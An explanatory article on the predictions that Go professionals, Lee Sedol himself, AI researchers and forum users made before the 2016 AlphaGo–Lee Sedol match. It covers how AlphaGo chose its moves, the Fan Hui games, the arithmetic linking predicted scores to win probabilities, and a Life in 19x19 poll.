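# Predictions of the 2016 AlphaGo–Lee Sedol match by Go professionals and AI researchers

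## What forecasters knew before the match

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, beat the South Korean professional Lee Sedol by four games to one. DeepMind, a London artificial-intelligence company that Google had bought two years earlier, built the program, staged the match and billed Lee as the best player of the previous decade. Many people recorded predictions in the weeks before the first game, including Lee, other professionals, developers of rival Go programs, AI researchers and users of forecasting websites. A large share expected Lee to win, some by five games to nil. They had little evidence, nearly all of it from a private match in London in October 2015, in which an earlier version of AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, the European champion.

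### The game and its ranks

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move, but a player who completely surrounds enemy stones removes them from the board. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Moving first gives Black an advantage, so White receives a fixed number of compensation points, called komi, which includes a half point to prevent draws. Many professional games end when a player judges their position hopeless and resigns. These games have no final margin, so it is harder to tell from the result how close they were.

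When two players differ in strength, the weaker one may put several stones on the board before play begins. Go players use these handicap stones to measure differences in strength. If one player is "two stones" stronger than another, they have roughly equal chances when the weaker player starts with two stones. A game without a handicap is called an even game.

Beginners hold kyu grades, which count down to 1 kyu as they improve. Amateur dan grades follow, counting up to about 7, and professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan. One amateur grade is worth about one handicap stone. Professional grades are much closer together in strength, and professionals keep their rank when their play declines, so 9 dan is better evidence of a player's career achievements than of current form. Fan Hui held 2 dan and Lee 9 dan, and Fortune (2016) used this difference to explain why a win over Lee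 meant so much more than one over Fan.

The simplest measure of progress in computer Go was the number of handicap stones a program needed to beat a professional. *Special Computer Go insert covering the AlphaGo v Fan Hui match* (Diamond and Manning, 2016) recounts that in 2008 the program MoGo, running on an 800-node supercomputer, beat an 8-dan professional with nine stones. The program Zen beat Takemiya Masaki, a 9 dan, with four stones in 2012 and another top professional with three in 2013. Without a handicap, Zen lost 3–1 to Franz-Josef Dickhut, a German 6-dan amateur, in October 2015, the month AlphaGo played Fan Hui in London. Public results therefore placed the best programs a little below the strongest amateurs. Jon Diamond, the president of the British Go Association, wrote in its *AlphaGo Match against Fan Hui* that he had expected it to take at least five to ten years for a program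 to beat the top humans.

### How AlphaGo chose its moves

Go was hard for computers mainly because of its size. Silver and Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo*, put its search space at more than a googol (10^100) times that of chess, far too large for a program to search exhaustively. From 2006 the strongest Go programs relied on Monte Carlo tree search instead. The program samples many possible continuations from the current position, spending more of its remaining samples on first moves that tend to end in wins. It then plays the move with the best results. The method needs no formula for judging an unfinished game, and it improves with faster hardware. Its weakness is that many of the sampled continuations are poorly played.

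AlphaGo kept the search and added two neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions of adjustable numbers tuned by training on examples. The policy network assigns a probability to each possible next move in a position, so the search can concentrate on a few candidates. The value network estimates the chance of winning from a position, so the search does not have to follow every line to the end of the game. AlphaGo scores the position where each simulated line stops by combining the value network's estimate with the result of a quick play-out to the end.

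DeepMind first trained the policy network on 30 million moves from games between strong human players, until it could predict the human's next move 57% of the time; the previous record was 44%. Versions of the network then played thousands of games against one another, and reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error procedure, strengthened the choices that led to wins. DeepMind also trained the value network on self-play games like these.

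Careful readers of this account had some reason to expect further progress. DeepMind could generate more self-play games whenever it liked. It could also add computers. On a single machine, AlphaGo had won 499 of 500 games against the other leading programs, and Silver and Hassabis reported that a version running on many machines was stronger still. DeepMind used the larger version against Fan, with 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs.

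### The London match

Fan Hui visited DeepMind's office from 5 to 9 October 2015. Toby Manning, the treasurer of the British Go Association, refereed, and he learned what the event was only after signing a non-disclosure agreement. Aja Huang, a DeepMind programmer and strong amateur player, placed the program's moves on a wooden board.

Fan and AlphaGo played five formal games in the mornings and five informal games in the afternoons. In the formal games, each side had one hour of thinking time followed by three 30-second periods of overtime, or byoyomi. A player who overruns a period loses it, and a player who overruns the last one loses the game. The informal games had only the three overtime periods. AlphaGo won the formal games 5–0 and the informal games 3–2.

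The 5–0 score, which made the headlines, was good evidence that the October version was stronger than Fan at that speed, but poor evidence of how much stronger. A player with a 55% chance of winning each game will sweep a five-game match about one time in twenty, and a player with an 87% chance will do so about half the time. The ten games also don't settle whether slower play favoured the machine. If speed had made no difference and Fan's two wins had fallen at random among the ten games, both would have been in the informal set 22% of the time.

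Manning wrote his commentary after discussing the games with Fan and Huang. The first game was quiet and close. He recorded AlphaGo as winning it by 1.5 points, though the usual game record gives 2.5, and he warned that he had not noted every detail at the time. Fan used up his hour and most of his overtime, while AlphaGo needed about 45 minutes. In the third game AlphaGo gave away a very large corner for too little in return, and Manning, in *AlphaGo v Fan Hui match*, called its move 60 "particularly crass". Fan then overreached at move 65 and lost a game that a simpler move would probably have won. He was so upset that he went for a walk to compose himself. His mistakes also decided several of the other games, and he thought he would do better with longer time limits.

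A sceptic could point to errors AlphaGo made in these games that a stronger opponent would have punished. But AlphaGo had reliably punished Fan's errors, and a program that plays calmly when it is ahead will not always show its full strength. Manning raised this possibility after losing a trial game to AlphaGo by about 17 points. It seemed to him to make a couple of elementary errors, but he thought perhaps it was only playing safe.

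Fan, who played the program, and Manning, who refereed, both said they had expected Fan to win, according to *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*, a *Nature* article reprinted in *Scientific American*.

DeepMind kept AlphaGo's match with Fan Hui secret until 27 January 2016, when *Nature* published its paper on the program. The paper included the moves of the five formal games, and the American Go Association (2016) put all five records on its website the same day. The moves of the informal games were not included. Outsiders knew that Fan had won two of these, the only games in which a professional had beaten the program, but could not see how. Manning revealed a few details, such as that the opening of the fifth formal game had already appeared in two of the informal games, but not enough for a reader to reconstruct a win.

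### How far apart the two players stood

Go has no official world ranking, so writers in 2016 relied on unofficial lists, which placed Fan Hui at about 630th and Lee at fourth or fifth. After the match, DW reported that the website Go Ratings had entered AlphaGo in fourth place, one position above Lee. Lee was therefore not the highest-ranked player at the time, and DeepMind had worded its phrase about the past decade carefully. Still, he ranked some six hundred places above Fan Hui, whom AlphaGo had beaten.

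Lee's rating was based on hundreds of games against other leading professionals. Fan's was much less reliable because he had lived in France since 2000 and played mostly in Europe, where he rarely faced the professionals from China, Japan and South Korea who make up most of any world list. In a thread titled *Fan Hui* on the Go forum Life in 19x19, one player argued that a rating is not even close to reliable until someone has played at least a dozen games against Asian professionals.

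Fan practised against AlphaGo in the months after his October defeat, and Business Insider's *A Go player increased their global ranking by 300 places* repeated a report that he had climbed from about 600th to about 300th in three months. He may have learned a great deal from the program, or his old ranking may have been too low. If it was too low, AlphaGo had beaten a stronger player in October than the rankings implied, and any estimate of the program's strength based on Fan's Elo rating (the measure of playing strength that such rankings use) would also have been too low.

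### The terms and result of the Seoul match

DeepMind announced the challenge to Lee on the same day as the *Nature* paper, and Google DeepMind (2016) published the full terms on 22 February. Lee and AlphaGo would play five even games at the Four Seasons Hotel in Seoul on 9, 10, 12, 13 and 15 March, under Chinese rules with a komi of 7.5 points. The winner would receive one million dollars, which would go to UNICEF, Go organisations and charities for science and technology education if AlphaGo won. All five games would be played even after one side had won the match, so forecasters could sensibly predict scores such as 5–0 or 4–1.

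Each side had two hours and then three overtime periods of 60 seconds, twice the allowance of the formal games in London. Forecasters disagreed about whom this would help. Fan had wanted more time, but a program that searches also gains from longer thinking, and AlphaGo had done better in the slower of its two sets of games against him. In the Korean version of their notes, the organisers anticipated that Lee would be asked whether the time limits would suit him, given how sharply Fan's results had differed between the two sets.

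AlphaGo won the match 4–1, securing it by winning the first three games. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) describes the first game as even throughout and reports that both sides used up their two hours in the second. Lee resigned the third game after 176 moves. He won the fourth, playing White, when AlphaGo made a mistake after his much-admired move 78 and resigned after move 180. The fifth game stayed close until late, and Lee resigned after 280 moves.

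### Five more months of work

DeepMind kept developing AlphaGo during the five months between the last game in London and the first in Seoul, so Lee played a newer version than the one that had beaten Fan. The *AlphaGo tutorial slides*, which date from after the match, label the program in the *Nature* paper version 13 and the Seoul program version 18. The October version later became known as AlphaGo Fan and the March version as AlphaGo Lee.

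Outsiders had six weeks, from 27 January to 9 March, to study the October version. They could replay its five formal games, read how it worked and look up its estimated strength in the *Nature* paper. They had no games by the March version. Zen and Facebook's new Go program played on a public server, where anyone could test them, but AlphaGo did not.

Yoo Changhyuk, a 9-dan professional and the head coach of the South Korean national team, was among the forecasters who acknowledged that AlphaGo's current strength was uncertain. He told the organisers that Lee would win easily if AlphaGo was still about as strong as it had been in October, but added that "we are not sure how much progress AlphaGo has made" since the games against Fan. A professional of his standing could judge the program's play well from the published records, but they were of little use to him in estimating how fast such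 a program improves.

The day before the first game, Brundage (2016) pointed out in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that DeepMind could measure its program's improvement by playing the current version against the October one. DeepMind had published no results from such games, so outsiders could judge them only by how confident its staff seemed.

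## Lee Sedol's forecast of a 5–0 or 4–1 win

Lee Sedol had no more evidence about AlphaGo than other outsiders, but he understood the October game records better than almost anyone and knew his own form. He gave his forecast several times between January and March.

### From the announcement to the first losses

Lee's first comment appeared on 27 January in the British Go Association's press release *Major Step Forward in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He had heard that the program was "surprisingly strong and getting stronger", but he was confident that he could win "at least this time". He did not predict a score. In the same release, Jaeho Yang, secretary general of the Korea Baduk Association (baduk is Korean for Go), thought the computer might win one or two games because Lee had never played a strong program.

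At a press conference in Seoul on 22 February, Lee Sedol said he expected to win 5–0 or 4–1. *Human champion certain he'll beat AI at ancient Chinese game* (Youkyung Lee, Associated Press, 2016) reports his view that AlphaGo had played slightly below his level in October and had not had enough time to improve since. But he said that if artificial intelligence kept advancing, the result of a match in a year or two would be "really hard to guess".

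The first version of Youkyung Lee's article said that Lee Sedol placed AlphaGo a few levels below himself. The translator later corrected this to "slightly lower", and the copy in the *Daily Herald*, an American newspaper, includes a note about the change. A gap of a few levels would have partly explained a 5–0 forecast, which is harder to reconcile with a slight gap.

On the same day Lee gave an interview to Sohn Suk-hee, a news presenter at the South Korean broadcaster JTBC. He again expected to win, and he thought the time limits were fair because they would put both sides under pressure. But he also said that if he won only 4–1, DeepMind might claim the real victory. JTBC's headline was his remark that winning by anything less than 5–0 would be meaningless. He seems to have been setting himself a standard as well as making a prediction, and listeners could easily confuse the two. He told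 the news agency Yonhap that DeepMind would have updated the program many times in four or five months, "but that isn't enough time to challenge me".

Lee lowered his forecast on 8 March, the day before the first game. After Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, explained at a press conference how AlphaGo worked, Lee said that it might have acquired human intuition to some extent. He now thought he would probably not win all five games, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Lee still sure of beating AlphaGo*. He was still confident of winning the match, because he doubted that a machine could yet equal human intuition. He hadn't fully understood the method, but the scale of the search worried him. A person might consider a thousand moves at most, he said, while the computer considered millions and narrowed them down. Even so, The Korea Times' *Lee Se-dol confident about beating AlphaGo*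 quotes him saying that he had never thought about losing the first game.

Reporters in the room disagreed about how far Lee Sedol had retreated from his forecast, though nobody reported that he had picked AlphaGo to win. Yoon, in *Human-AI showdown begins 1 p.m.*, took him to mean that he might drop a game if he made a human mistake. Youkyung Lee, in *Go master*, wrote that he might not win the match, and called this his first admission of weakness. The words she quotes ("If there are human mistakes, I could lose") fit either reading.

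The games changed Lee's mind much faster than the presentation had. After losing the first game, he said he was in shock, according to *AI Computer Wins First Match against Master Go Champion* (Chouard, 2016), a report from Seoul. After the second, he said that AlphaGo had played a nearly perfect game and that he had never felt ahead. He had forecast four or five wins before the match, but now promised to try to win at least one.

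Lee Sedol won the fourth game on 13 March, after three losses, and recalled his forecast at the press conference afterwards. *Q&As 'I'll never exchange this win for anything in the world'* (Lee and Park, 2017) quotes him as saying that if he had won three games and then lost the fourth, as he had expected might happen, it would have greatly affected his reputation. He was delighted to win one game after three defeats.

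### His reasons

Lee based his confidence on the level AlphaGo had shown in October, the short time it had had to improve, and human intuition. The first reason is the strongest, since he was well qualified to judge a game record. But judging by his own results, a slight advantage rarely produces a 5–0 score. In 2015 he won 53 of 80 games (66%), mostly against other professionals, and a player who wins 66% of games will sweep a five-game match about one time in eight. To expect a sweep, Lee had to believe that AlphaGo was much weaker than his usual opponents.

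His second reason is hard to reconcile with his own view of how the program might progress. If it was slightly weaker than he was in October and could be his equal a year or two later, steady improvement would have closed between a fifth and two-fifths of the gap by March. Professionals of Lee's age rarely change much in five months, and he may have judged the program by that standard. According to HanCinema's *Baduk Champ to Face Off Against Proto-Artificial Intelligence*, Hassabis said on 22 February that AlphaGo had been in training for 18 months. About 14 of those months came before the London match, so by March the program had trained for roughly a third longer than when it beat Fan. Lee could not know how much the extra training had improved the program, and he assumed the improvement was small.

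The third reason, human intuition, had more to do with the kind of player AlphaGo was than with how well it had played. Lee thought that strong players had a feel for good moves that a computer lacked. But AlphaGo's policy network did something very similar, and the *Nature* paper had described it. Lee's change of mind on 8 March therefore came from information published six weeks earlier. The change also suggests that he based his February forecast on the game records and hardly at all on how the program worked.

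He had not tested the program himself, although HanCinema quotes him as saying that he trained against AlphaGo for one or two hours a day. According to three reports of the 8 March press conference, he instead spent an hour or two a day imagining the games in his head. Lee Hojoon of the South Korean newspaper ETNews, who wrote one of the three, adds that Lee Sedol was trying to get used to playing alone, since he would have no opponent whose mood he could read. This version is much more likely, because Lee Sedol would hardly have needed Hassabis to tell him what AlphaGo could do if he had been playing it every day.

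### What the predicted score implies

A predicted score says something about the chance of winning each game, and this in turn gives a chance of losing the match. The simplest way to connect them is to assume that Lee has the same probability *p* of winning every game and that no game affects the next. With all five games certain to take place, the chance of each result follows from counting the ways it can happen:

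- Lee wins 5–0 with probability *p*⁵.
- Lee wins 4–1 with probability 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*), because the lost game can be any of the five.
- Lee wins 3–2 with probability 10*p*³(1 − *p*)², because there are ten ways to choose the two lost games.

Dividing the first of these by the second gives *p*/[5(1 − *p*)], which is greater than 1 only when *p* is above 5/6, so 5–0 is the most likely score only if Lee's chance of winning each game is above 5/6. Dividing the second by the third gives *p*/[2(1 − *p*)], so 4–1 is more likely than 3–2 when *p* is above 2/3. A forecaster who considers 4–1 the most likely score therefore gives Lee between a 67% and an 83% chance in each game. The table shows what these figures mean for AlphaGo.

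| Lee's chance of winning each game | Lee wins 5–0 | Lee wins 4–1 | AlphaGo wins the match | AlphaGo wins it 4–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 3.1% | 15.6% | 50% | 1 in 6 |
| 2/3 | 13.2% | 32.9% | 21% | 1 in 24 |
| 5/6 | 40.2% | 40.2% | 3.5% | 1 in 311 |
| 9/10 | 59.0% | 32.8% | 0.9% | 1 in 2,222 |

Lee predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1. Those two scores are equally likely if his chance of winning each game is exactly 5/6. He would then have about an 80% chance of winning by one of them, and AlphaGo would have about a 3.5% chance of winning the match. The actual result, a 4–1 win for AlphaGo, would happen about once in 311 matches. Lee had won more than five-sixths of his games in only one year of his career, 2010, when he won 74 and lost 14.

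Lee's forecast is also consistent with a lower *p*. If he thought a 5–0 or 4–1 win was only slightly more likely than not, *p* would be about 69%, and AlphaGo would have an 18% chance of winning the match. Lee sounded surer than that in February, but he never gave a probability, and the difference between 3.5% and 18% is large.

By the same arithmetic, his retreat on 8 March looks smaller than the newspapers made it seem. He said that he would probably not win all five games, which is true for any *p* below 87%. At the 5/6 that fits his February forecast, he already had a 60% chance of losing at least one game. Taken literally, his new statement was compatible with AlphaGo having less than a 2% chance of winning the match. His talk of nervousness and human error suggests that his confidence fell further, though we can't tell by how much.

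The assumption that the games are independent is only partly reasonable. Hassabis said that AlphaGo would not change during the match because it needed thousands of games to learn anything. But Lee could tire or become discouraged, and after the fifth game he said that humans were no match for the machine in psychological factors and concentration.

Outsiders could only guess at the strength of the March version of AlphaGo, which Lee would face in all five games. He could therefore sincerely predict a sweep and still have good reason to worry about losing. Suppose, for illustration, that he thought it 80% likely that AlphaGo was close to its October level, so that he would win 90% of games, and 20% likely that it had improved enormously, so that he would win only 30%. His most likely score would be 5–0, and he would have a 74% chance of winning 5–0 or 4–1. But AlphaGo would have a 17% chance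 of winning the match, and about a 7% chance of winning it 4–1.

Early results also matter much more under this second model. One loss would raise the chance that Lee was facing the greatly improved version from 20% to 64%, and a second would raise it to 92%. If the games were independent and Lee was certain of his *p*, two losses would not change his forecast for the third game. His behaviour during the match fits the second model better, since after two losses he was hoping for a single win.

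### Whether he believed it

Players have reasons to sound confident that are unrelated to what they expect. DeepMind was promoting the match, and its notes for the February press conference include a question to Lee about how confident he was of winning. In the same notes, a question for the Korea Baduk Association gives DeepMind's own estimate as 50:50. Lee may also have felt that he was speaking for Go players, many of whom would have been dismayed to hear him doubt himself. Bravado is often meant to unsettle an opponent, but nothing Lee said could unsettle AlphaGo.

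The prize money does little to explain Lee's forecast. He would receive 150,000 dollars for playing and 20,000 for each game he won, on top of the million-dollar prize for winning the match. The total for winning all five games was 1.25 million, the figure HanCinema gives. He had a strong financial reason to win the match but almost none to predict a sweep, since a 5–0 win paid only 20,000 dollars more than a 4–1 win and the prediction itself paid nothing.

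Lee's character made him unlikely to recite a forecast that someone else had written for him, but quite likely to overrate himself. When he retired in 2019, the South Korean news site MyDaily described him as an outspoken and very proud player who had repeatedly challenged the Go establishment. As a 3 dan in 1999, he had refused to play in the Korea Baduk Association's promotion tournament, and the association eventually changed its system.

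Lee's later recollections are more useful, although both date from years after he knew the result. In *8 years later*, written for Google in 2024, Lee says he expected an easy victory when he was invited and saw the match as a casual experiment. Google had an interest in this account because it makes AlphaGo's win look more surprising. But it fits what Lee did at the time. He accepted the challenge within five minutes, reportedly before anyone had mentioned a fee, which would be odd for a player who saw a serious risk of losing to a machine in public.

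Lee gave a different account of the eve of the match on a television variety show in 2020. Kang's *'Master in the House' Lee Sedol Confesses* quotes him as saying he felt the day before that expecting to win was unrealistic, and that he was "already losing" as he listened to Hassabis. In public that day he had said he was still confident. Hindsight may have sharpened the memory, and Lee added that he still started the first game thinking he would win. The two recollections are compatible, because the first is about the invitation and the second is about the day before the match. Lee probably believed his forecast when he made it on 22 February and was less confident by 8 March than he said.

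## What other Go professionals and players concluded from the Fan Hui games

Other professionals studied the same five game records as Lee, and most of them also expected him to win. They gave their forecasts in online reviews, interviews with Go organisations and comments that DeepMind collected for its publicity. Those who were less sure mostly thought AlphaGo might have improved since October.

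### Forecasts by professionals

Two collections contain most of the Chinese forecasts. On 29 January the American Go E-Journal's *Chinese Professionals React to the Historic AlphaGo Win* (2016) translated a discussion from WeiqiTV, an online Go channel. On 11 February the European Go Federation's *In the “aftermath” of AlphaGo* (2016) translated interviews with several world champions. The South Korean forecasts come mainly from Google DeepMind's press release of 22 February.

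| Player | Published | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Hajin Lee, 3 dan | 27 January | Even chances |
| Myungwan Kim, 9 dan | 28 January and 1 February | Lee wins |
| Ke Jie, 9 dan | 29 January | Lee wins |
| Shi Yue, 9 dan | 29 January and 11 February | A difficult opponent for Lee; no winner named |
| Chou Chun-hsun, 9 dan | 11 February | AlphaGo has no chance |
| Chang Hao, 9 dan | 11 February | AlphaGo is no match for a top player |
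| Lee Changho, 9 dan | 22 February | Lee wins |
| Kang Dongyoon, 9 dan | 22 February | Lee wins, but drops at least one game |
| Yoo Changhyuk, 9 dan | 22 February | Lee wins easily if AlphaGo has not improved; otherwise uncertain |
| Park Junghwan, Ke Jie and Iyama Yuta, all 9 dan | 6 March | Lee wins 5–0 |

The last row is the least certain. It comes from a 2016 thread on the forum Life in 19x19, *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?*, where Kirby summarised a Korean article and wrote that the three players "basically" all expected 5–0.

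Ke Jie, who was first in the unofficial world rankings, had been more careful in January. The American Go E-Journal quotes him as saying, "The 5 games were not that impressive, but the scary part is, AI improves." He was confident that he could beat AlphaGo then, but found it hard to say whether he could later. DeepMind's press release repeated his prediction that Lee would win but left out his remark about AI improving.

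Shi Yue thought AlphaGo had reached professional level but was still well below the top players. He expected Lee to have a hard time in March because the program was improving so fast. Chou Chun-hsun had played against Go programs since 1998 and had not expected one to beat a professional like Fan until 2020. After watching the five games, he wrote that AlphaGo "will not stand a chance" against Lee but should reach the top players' level by 2017, a forecast that also proved too late.

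Lee Changho thought DeepMind would hardly have issued the challenge unless it believed it could win, but he still picked Lee Sedol. Kang Dongyoon, who had gone through the game records, said that AlphaGo played really well but made huge mistakes in joseki, the standard sequences of moves in a corner (the Korean version of the release has the word for joseki, and the English version has "standard procedures"). He disagreed with people who thought Lee was getting a million dollars for nothing, and said he would have been afraid in Lee's place.

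None of these players picked AlphaGo. Hajin Lee, who was also secretary general of the International Go Federation, came closest, giving each side a 50% chance in the interviews reprinted by Scientific American. She said that when she first heard of the challenge, she thought the challenger had no idea how strong Lee Sedol was, "but actually it was I who had no idea how strong the computer was". She had since heard more about AlphaGo, and she knew Lee Sedol's strength personally.

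Her comments on the game records were less favourable to the program. After reviewing the first four formal games, she told Manning that AlphaGo seemed stronger than Fan, though she couldn't tell by how much, and that she still doubted it was strong enough to play the world's top professionals. These doubts came from studying its moves, while her even forecast drew on what she had heard about the program. The two statements appeared within two days of each other, and we don't know which opinion she formed first.

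Fan Hui may also have expected AlphaGo to win. *The Twilight of the Gods*, a later history from the online Go school Go Magic, claims that every Go player was sure Lee would win except Fan and DeepMind's team. The claim is wrong about everyone else, because Hajin Lee had called the match even and some amateurs had picked AlphaGo, but it is plausible about Fan, who had been practising against the program. In January, though, when a WeiqiTV presenter asked Fan whether he would be confident in another match against AlphaGo, he replied that it was a secret.

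### How reviewers judged the program

Most of these forecasts relied on the same procedure, though few players spelled it out. A reviewer plays through a game record and marks the program's apparent mistakes. The reviewer then looks for their causes, since a general weakness in the program will lead to more mistakes of the same kind, while a single slip may not. Next, the reviewer considers whether Fan punished each mistake and whether Lee would have. If Lee would have punished more of them and avoided Fan's own errors, the reviewer predicts that Lee will win.

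Myungwan Kim gave the most detailed public assessment. On 28 January he told the American Go E-Journal that AlphaGo had played like a human professional and might beat Kim himself, but that he didn't think it could beat Lee. He promised to explain why in a broadcast the next day. On 1 February, SiliconANGLE's *Google’s AlphaGo “plays just like a human,” says top ranked Go player* (2016) quoted him as saying, "No offense, but it's not going to happen." He said that unless AlphaGo improved significantly by March, it would probably need a handicap against Lee.

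A user of the forecasting site Good Judgment Open summarised Kim's reasons. Kim thought AlphaGo was good at reading (working out sequences of moves in advance) and was not afraid of ko, a kind of fight in which the players take turns capturing the same point. But it did not understand sente, the initiative a player gains by making a move the opponent has to answer, and it followed common patterns where the position called for something else. It was good at taking territory directly but tended to miss moves that made the opponent's stones less valuable. Kim also thought it sometimes found very strong moves without understanding them, and so played them at the wrong time.

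Younggil An, an 8 dan, published a commentary on the fifth formal game on 29 January, according to *Lee Sedol vs Alpha go* (2016), another thread on Life in 19x19. A forum member who had read it reported that An found several mistakes by AlphaGo but judged its endgame perfect. On 6 March the American Go E-Journal, drawing partly on Go Game Guru, the website that carried An's commentary, described a consensus among professionals that DeepMind would not have been celebrating if AlphaGo had played a top professional in October. This may well have been right, but it applied only to AlphaGo's strength in October.

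Kim called move 31 of the second formal game, an early move by AlphaGo as Black, a mistake. In *Lee Sedol vs AlphaGo*, where he used Kim's review to make his own forecast, Kierulf explains that it would have been the right local move in some positions, but that AlphaGo had not understood this one well enough to see that it was wrong here.

The reviewer has now identified a mistake and its cause. Fan told WeiqiTV that he had got a good result from an early corner sequence in this game and then "screwed up" in the lower right. A player of Lee's strength would be much less likely to waste a good start. The cause also seemed likely to last. Kierulf argued that DeepMind could not correct the mistake by training the network on this one position, because the position would count for very little beside 30 million others. Lee could therefore expect similar mistakes in March and would take advantage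 of them.

This argument is weakest on the size of the mistake. Kim and Kierulf thought move 31 was wrong, but a forecast also depends on how much AlphaGo lost by it, in points or in its chance of winning, and on how often Lee made mistakes of the same size. Top professionals regularly find errors in their own games. Kierulf's point about the single position is correct, but, as he acknowledged, DeepMind could also retrain the whole network on many more positions, which would change its choices in thousands of situations at once.

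Kim also tried to work out from the moves how DeepMind had trained the program. He found its style patient and gentle, like that of Japanese players, and wondered whether Japanese games had dominated the training data. But according to the *Nature* paper, the training games came from an online server called KGS. Uberdude, a British amateur who followed the discussion on Life in 19x19, pointed out that most of the strong players on KGS were amateurs and few were Japanese.

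### How far behind Lee?

Reviewers who thought AlphaGo was weaker than Lee disagreed about how much weaker. Kim thought it would need a handicap but did not say how large. According to the forum's translation of a Korean interview, Lee said in early March that the October game records showed he could give it two stones and still win.

Luo Xihe, a Chinese 9 dan, was confident that he could beat AlphaGo while giving it four stones. He based this on other results, not on the moves in the Fan Hui games. He had won most of the more than 100 games he played against the program Zen while giving it nine stones, and he had heard that AlphaGo won 70% of its games when it gave Zen four, a difference of five stones.

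Luo's estimate is much too high. Zen had beaten top professionals with a handicap of three or four stones, so the copy that lost to Luo with nine stones must have been far weaker, perhaps because it ran on an ordinary computer. Because AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui without a handicap, Luo's estimate also implies that he could have given Fan more than four stones, which few players would have believed any professional could do.

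John Tilley, an amateur, offered a better way to estimate the gap between Fan and Lee. At the Osaka world fair in 1970 he had met Murakami Bunsho, a leading amateur who had beaten Sakata, one of the best professionals in Japan, in an even game the year before. Murakami told him that he would still need two stones to be confident of beating Sakata. Tilley thought Murakami was about as strong as Fan, or a little stronger. On this evidence, Lee was around two stones stronger than Fan, and AlphaGo would have to be too in order to match him.

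Tilley still expected the gap to take a long time to close. Cho Chikun, later one of Japan's greatest players, needed six years in Japan to become a professional and about twelve more to start winning the biggest titles. Tilley said AlphaGo had done "the 'easy' bit". CutFirstThinkLater, a forum member living in South Korea, replied that humans slow down at that level because they are near the limit of their abilities, and that a machine's limit could be somewhere else. This is the main problem with Tilley's comparison, although the reply did not show how fast AlphaGo was improving.

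### Why the mistakes were a poor guide

AlphaGo tries to maximise its chance of winning, and its search counts a simulated half-point win the same as a 30-point win. If one move leads to a 15-point win 90% of the time and another leads to a half-point win 95% of the time, AlphaGo would choose the second, which a reviewer who counts points would see as a loss of 14.5 points. Such moves are most common when the program is ahead. A loose move from a winning position is therefore weak evidence of poor judgement, and a narrow final margin is weak evidence that the game was close.

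This explains only some of the mistakes. Move 31 of the second game came too early for AlphaGo to be protecting a lead. It also doesn't explain why AlphaGo gave away a corner in the third game, when Fan could still have won. Kang's complaint about joseki also concerns the opening. The reviewers had found real weaknesses in the October version, but they were wrong to treat all the odd moves as equally informative.

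Fan's play may also have limited how well AlphaGo had to play. Hajin Lee wrote that "maybe it becomes stronger when it faces a stronger opponent". She did not explain how, but one possible reason is that nearly every sensible move wins after an opponent makes a serious error. A good move and an excellent one then give AlphaGo almost the same chance of winning, and its search may choose either. Against a stronger player the position stays balanced for longer, so a poor move lowers that chance by much more and the search is more likely to avoid it.

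Fan told WeiqiTV that he was "completely destroyed mentally" by the third and fourth games and had no confidence left. AlphaGo's wins in those games are therefore weaker evidence of its strength than wins over Fan at his best would have been. Kang rejected the idea that Fan had been too weak to bring out AlphaGo's level, and thought the program had shown enough of it.

### The Life in 19x19 poll

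Uberdude opened a poll on the forum on 28 January, the day after the announcement, and started the thread in which Kirby and Tilley later posted. Voters chose one of seven answers.

| Answer | Votes |
|---|---|
| Lee wins 5–0 | 29 |
| Lee wins 4–1 | 35 |
| Lee wins 3–2 | 16 |
| Too close to call | 10 |
| AlphaGo wins 3–2 | 5 |
| AlphaGo wins 4–1 | 12 |
| AlphaGo wins 5–0 | 6 |

Of the 113 votes, 80 went to Lee, 64 of them for 5–0 or 4–1, and 23 went to AlphaGo. Voting continued after the match had begun, so these totals are not quite a forecast. Uberdude posted what he called the final results just before the first game, and after that game he counted 28 votes for a 5–0 win by Lee and 17 for AlphaGo by any score. After the fifth game, he congratulated the 7 people who had correctly picked AlphaGo to win 4–1, but the table now shows 12 votes for that score.

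So at least seven votes came after the first game, six of them for AlphaGo, and five people seem to have voted for the exact result once they knew it. If the totals for the other answers haven't changed since before the match, AlphaGo had 17 of 106 votes (16%) then, compared with 20% in the current table.

The poll asked for a score, and people who were close to undecided could still vote for Lee, so even the earlier figure doesn't mean that the forum gave AlphaGo a 16% chance. CutFirstThinkLater, for example, thought a 4–1 win for Lee the most likely result, with a 5–0 win for AlphaGo close behind. He rated the two sides' chances as nearly equal and sided with the majority, but said he would bet on AlphaGo because so many people were underestimating it.

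He argued that top professionals are close in strength because they are all near the limit of what people can do. That limit doesn't apply to a machine, so AlphaGo would probably be either clearly weaker or clearly stronger than Lee, and in Go even a modest difference in strength gives a lopsided score. He also thought that the professionals were judging from the Fan Hui games and older programs, without much understanding of how AlphaGo worked.

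Other forum members who picked AlphaGo also said little about its moves. Calvin Clark pointed out that Lee would not get stronger between January and March, while AlphaGo almost certainly would. He added that DeepMind could study Lee's games, while Lee had almost none of AlphaGo's, and he doubted that Google meant to give away a million dollars. Uberdude answered that this was a small sum for Google and that the publicity was already worth more. Another voter, mhlepore, expected AlphaGo to win 3–2 because programs rarely make mistakes late in a game, so even a small lead for the program is hard to overcome.

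A voter called thirdfogie took An's list of mistakes as a sign that AlphaGo could be beaten, and Hajin Lee's remark as a sign that it might play better against Lee Sedol. He predicted that Lee Sedol would win 3–2.

### Revisions during the match

AlphaGo's first win ruled out the 5–0 score predicted for Lee, its second ruled out 4–1, and its third ruled out 3–2. But many players treated the first loss as a lapse by Lee rather than as evidence about the program.

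After the first game, Jiang Zhujiu, a Chinese 9 dan, told Zhu Shiqi of the Chinese news site Phoenix (2016) that he had expected the computer to win only the fifth game, because it would need time to learn. This amounts to a 4–1 forecast for Lee, although Jiang was recalling it after the match had begun. His reason was mistaken, since DeepMind had said that AlphaGo would not change during the match. He thought Lee had started very well, then relaxed and made an uncharacteristic error. But he also said that AlphaGo had played the second half of the game like Lee Changho, at the level of a top professional.

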